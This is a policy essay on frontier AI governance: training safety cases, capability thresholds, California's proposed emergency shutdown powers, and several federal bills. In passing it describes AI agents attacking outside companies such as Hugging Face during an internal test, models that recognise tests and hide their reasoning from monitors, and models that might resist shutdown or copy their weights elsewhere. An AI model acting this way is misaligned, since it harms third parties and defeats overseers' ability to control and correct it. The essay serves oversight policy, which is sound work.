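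Apollo Research is examining similar claims at OpenAI. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, the claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, strong tests do not bring out such behavior, models have not attempted it in internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it.

### Can anyone argue safety for unknown abilities?

Critics doubt that a safety case written before training can mean much, because a developer only learns what a model can do by training it. thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines are far better than current practice, but that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, about the habit of listing risks, because a list contains only what somebody has thought of. OpenAI partly agrees, and doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation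 or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new and unexpected complexity.

A company needs a safety case only for the next stretch of training, without having to predict the finished model, as long as it sets limits that end the run before the model gets beyond what the evidence covers. Similarly, a chemist can safely heat an unfamiliar mixture a few degrees at a time if she has decided at what pressure to turn off the burner. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar checkpoint system, suggested by Amodei, in which a model that reached a set capability level could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

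Some evidence can come from smaller runs. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards. It had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the most serious level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Developers can use small runs to check whether a monitor works, but not to find abilities that appear only in large runs.

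Stopping rules depend on a measurement, and the reply is weaker on what to measure. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. But perplexity does not reflect most gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more dangerous during a run while its perplexity barely changed. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are also hard to compare between companies.

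The proposal's better candidate for the first threshold is whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A company could plausibly argue that a training run is safe as long as its isolation would hold against a hostile model and its monitors can still follow what the agents do. When a model can recognize tests and hide its reasoning, a low number of incidents is no longer strong evidence of safety. The company may then be unable to write an honest safety case, and under this method it would have to wait. If, as some critics say, nobody could make a safety case for such a model, that is a reason not to train it yet.

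A company under pressure may write the safety case anyway. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He said its sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and the cancelled Astra release supports that claim. A regulator could ask each developer how many proposed runs it had refused or stopped because of a weak safety case. If a developer had refused or stopped none in a year of frontier training, the regulator should read its next case very carefully.

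## Proposed laws that combine these parts, and the power to stop

No American law lets an official stop a frontier developer from training a model, so a regulator who found a weak safety case today could do little about it. In late 2026, California's government and several members of Congress proposed laws that would give officials much more power. The proposals all include outside evaluation and a way to block a dangerous model, but they differ on how early officials could step in.

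### California's report

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, would have required developers to write safety protocols before they started training and to build in a way to shut their models down. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new laws, including some measures from the vetoed bill. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. One of its four outside advisers, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed a government registry of frontier models.

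SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a new report, which recommends that the state set minimum standards and that independent testers check companies at every stage of training, development and deployment. Licensed private auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and assess each large developer continually. They would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If METR had worked under this rule, California would have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report on the company's research speed.

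CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise. Officials might also assign auditors to companies, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Wiblin, who supports the plan, points out that it puts the burden of proof on the company. If a company could not show that it complied with the rules, a court could forbid it from developing further models until it did. This is weaker than requiring a licence to train, since a company needs no permission to begin. But it applies the logic of a safety case to the whole company, and a frontier developer would worry far more about being barred from developing its next model than about SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

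Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report most critical incidents. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack revealed. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The report's boldest recommendation is that companies disclose every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state be able to cap that share if it judges the risk unacceptable. Because the cap would limit only a share, a company could use more compute for automated research as its total compute grew. It might also have an employee approve each experiment an agent designs, then report the work as human research. Wiblin warns that the law needs a definition companies can't get around by relabelling their work.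 Quarterly figures may also come too late, because a company can finish more than one new model in a quarter.

### How an emergency shutdown would work

Every large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check it. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the plan would have to cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Testers would look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights to another server, or outsiders getting hold of the controls.

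The company would be responsible for acting first. If it refused or failed to contain the danger, state officials could order a shutdown. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review, although the company could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

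Suppose a company's coding agents break into a hospital's network, and the company leaves them running while it investigates. If the danger met the standard for an order, officials could make the company cut those agents off from the internet while other customers kept using the same model to write letters. If the agents had taken over part of the company's own computing cluster, officials might have to order a complete shutdown.

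The legislature should name the official who can sign an order, so that nobody has to decide who has that authority during an emergency. It should also make each order expire on a set date unless a judge extends it, because the officials who issued it may be slow to admit that the danger is over.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would count. No other federal agency could suspend development, deployment or internal use.

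Anthropic understandably wanted this, since in June the government had forced it to withdraw two models without explanation. But a judge will usually need at least a few hours, and agents can do a lot of damage in that time, so California's order of events is better for a real emergency, as long as a judge reviews the decision within days.

#### Would it have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

The power to order a stop probably would not have helped. The attack was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so state officials would not have known whom to order to stop. The reporting rule might have helped more, if OpenAI had treated the behavior it saw in May as a loss of control and told the state within two days.

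The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill written in response to the attack, would not have covered it either, for other reasons. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A shutdown law should cover every model a company runs, including during safety tests, when engineers may have deliberately weakened the safeguards.

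No shutdown power can recall weights that have left the company. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and Congress ended a similar combination of regulation and promotion in nuclear power.

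The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the office that tested Fable 5's safeguards, could also set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

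Limits on inputs could address one weakness of California's cap, because CAISI could restrict a company's total research compute as well as the automated share. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company like Hugging Face could then seek compensation even if no official had foreseen the attack.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

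The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version required developers to publish a report when they released a new or substantially modified model. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Violations could cost $1 million a day. That version would have barred states from adding substantive duties in several areas, including incident reporting and outside audits. Representative Lori Trahan's revision, which she summarized on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules.

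### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, which announced Anthropic's delayed training run, also outlined principles for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarizes them:

- Companies would assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before release, and report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test and audit models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.
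- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- The law would limit AI systems' ability to build their own successors. To begin with, a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The law would slow the development of the most powerful models, either by limiting the compute used to make models more capable, or by banning training and deployment beyond a set level of capability without adequate safeguards.

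A 90-day wait would change how companies work. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each had counted as significantly more powerful, the company could not have used a model for capabilities research until after its successor had finished training.

On the last principle, Amodei prefers capability levels to compute limits. Capability levels reward a company for developing better safeguards, because it can then continue, whereas a compute cap allows a careful company no more research than a careless one. But the levels depend on tests that models may recognize as tests, and an auditor can count chips much more reliably than measure capabilities. California's proposal for disclosing and capping compute is therefore a useful backup to Amodei's plan, even if officials would rather act on capabilities.

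| Proposal | Whom it covers | When it acts | Who inspects | What officials or courts could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's report | Large frontier developers | Training, internal use and release | Auditors licensed by the state | Any model in an emergency, automated research above a cap, and further development by a company that can't show compliance |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Before internal use and before release, with possible limits on development | Government evaluators inside companies | Releases, dangerous models in an emergency, and growth beyond set limits |
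| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release | Independent verification organizations | Release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | At release, plus reports on internal risks (July version) | Licensed verification organizations | Dangerous models |
| Amodei's principles | Developers of the most powerful models | Before training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Releases, early use in AI research, and training without adequate safeguards |

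### Why some proposals keep approval before release

The MONITOR Act relies most on release approval. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's principles also let officials block a release, but add checks on earlier stages. California's report relies on continuing evaluation and emergency orders instead of a licence for each model.

Supporters of release checks mostly argue that companies should prove their products are safe before the public depends on them. Maloy wants developers "to show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, in a June essay, compared models to aircraft that must pass inspection before they fly. Aviation regulators approve the factory as well as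 the aircraft, so the comparison supports checking how models are developed as well as the finished models.

The events of June 2026 provide a better reason for a licensing law, because they showed that the government will block a release when it is alarmed enough, with or without such a law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that unpredictable decisions slow innovation, damage public trust and may even let more dangerous models through if politics decides the outcome. A statute could set published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Schiff's approach would improve on secret negotiations if it included these provisions, though it would still not cover a model that a company never planned to sell.

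### Legal status and the earliest dates

None of these proposals is law. California's legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research when he welcomed the report. Wiblin describes how soon a California law could take effect:

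- An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.
- An urgency measure would take effect on the day the governor signed it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so the party could pass one only with few defections.
- A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. If a session ended in late February, for instance, the law would apply from around the end of May.

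Officials would still have to write standards and license auditors. The reporting deadlines and shutdown power could work sooner, because they depend less on new institutions.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is before the House, but Trahan had not released the text of her revision a week after summarizing it. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Amodei's principles are only an outline for a law.

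Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need votes from around 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development, so a law with limits on research would probably need those votes.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Trump signed it in March 2027, it would not require the evaluators and standards until September 2028, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Congress should bring forward the disclosure duties too, since companies already have the records and officials will need them to write the standards.

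### Objections and replies

#### Constitutional challenges

Wiblin expects companies to challenge a California law on grounds of free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders, and due process.

American courts are wary of laws that force companies to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. An AI company might object to being required to publish an essay on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. A requirement to report quarterly compute figures is easier to defend because the figures are facts, and the state could keep them confidential.

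A company could also argue that a model's output is protected speech and that a shutdown order restricts it. Courts have not settled how far this protection goes. The state would have a strong case for stopping agents from breaking into computers, but a weaker one for shutting a model down because of what it wrote. Where they can, officials should base an order on what the model is doing or is about to do.

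State AI rules that treat local and outside companies alike have a good chance of surviving the objection about state borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A shutdown order is more vulnerable to that objection because it could cut off customers in Ohio as well as California. The state's case would be strongest against a company that runs its models from San Francisco. For a developer based elsewhere, officials might have to limit the order to access from California.

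Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes away someone's property or stops their business, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials close a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. California's proposed order follows the same pattern, and the legislature should copy the short deadline. It also needs to define "loss of human control", because a judge can't properly review an order without knowing what officials had to prove.

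#### Too few experts

Officials who cannot evaluate models can make little use of a power to block them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a federal plan from OpenAI, arguing that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

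This supports the SAFE AI Act's choice of government evaluators, though CAISI would have to compete for them with companies that pay much more. California's use of private auditors spreads the work, but Wiblin says there aren't yet enough of them to examine every developer in depth. A shortage of evaluators does the most harm under release approval, because an agency that can't finish its reviews must either delay every model or approve some without examining them properly. Evaluators inside a company can spend their limited time on the riskiest work. A handful of AI companies would also need far fewer inspectors than the country's nuclear plants do.

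#### Rules that favor large companies

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes rules to hold back its rivals. David Sacks made this charge in 2025, and Anthropic's October draft gave it some support because the draft would have overridden certain state laws. One of the company's lobbyists later promised to revise it, and Amodei now says states should be free to set stricter rules. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that real capture takes years and mostly happens in private, whereas the argument over AI is public.

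Size thresholds protect most small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's draft covered developers of very large models only if they also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Permanent evaluators would still take a larger share of income from a company just above the threshold than from OpenAI. Legislators could let such a company share evaluators with others, but it should still face some inspection if it trains models as dangerous as those of the leading companies.

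#### Developers abroad

None of these laws would cover a foreign developer that does no business in the United States, so American companies may complain that they are being slowed down for nothing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, so American rules can prevent some of the danger whatever other countries do. California can also regulate companies based elsewhere that do business there, and Wiblin thinks the leading developers could not move their researchers out of the state within months, though they could over several years.

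The rivalry with China is a stronger argument against a long cap on research than against audits or an emergency stop. A long cap could eliminate most of the American lead, while a week-long shutdown would reduce it only slightly.

#### Calls for a ban

Representative Greg Casar thinks these proposals are too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If nobody could control such a system, a 90-day wait would not make it safe. But officials would still have to decide which models the ban covered and check that no company was secretly training one, and for that they would need most of the same evaluators and compute records.

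#### The case for voluntary commitments

The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and Trump's accord with six companies calls for them to hire outside auditors but creates no penalties. The Cato Institute argues that this approach lets the rules change as quickly as the technology. Audits of a company's procedures can find flaws before anyone is hurt and, if something still goes wrong, help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. These are good arguments for auditing, but they apply equally to legally required audits.

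Cato also recognizes the main weakness, which is that a new company can decline to sign. A court might treat the commitments as the standard that every careful developer should meet, but only after years of lawsuits. Smaller companies also had no part in writing the commitments, which may one day bind them.

Cato's strongest criticism is that the accord does not limit what officials may do to a company that disappoints them. Officials could again use export controls to force a model off the market. A company that fears arbitrary punishment therefore has a reason to want a law with defined offences, limited penalties and a right to go to court.
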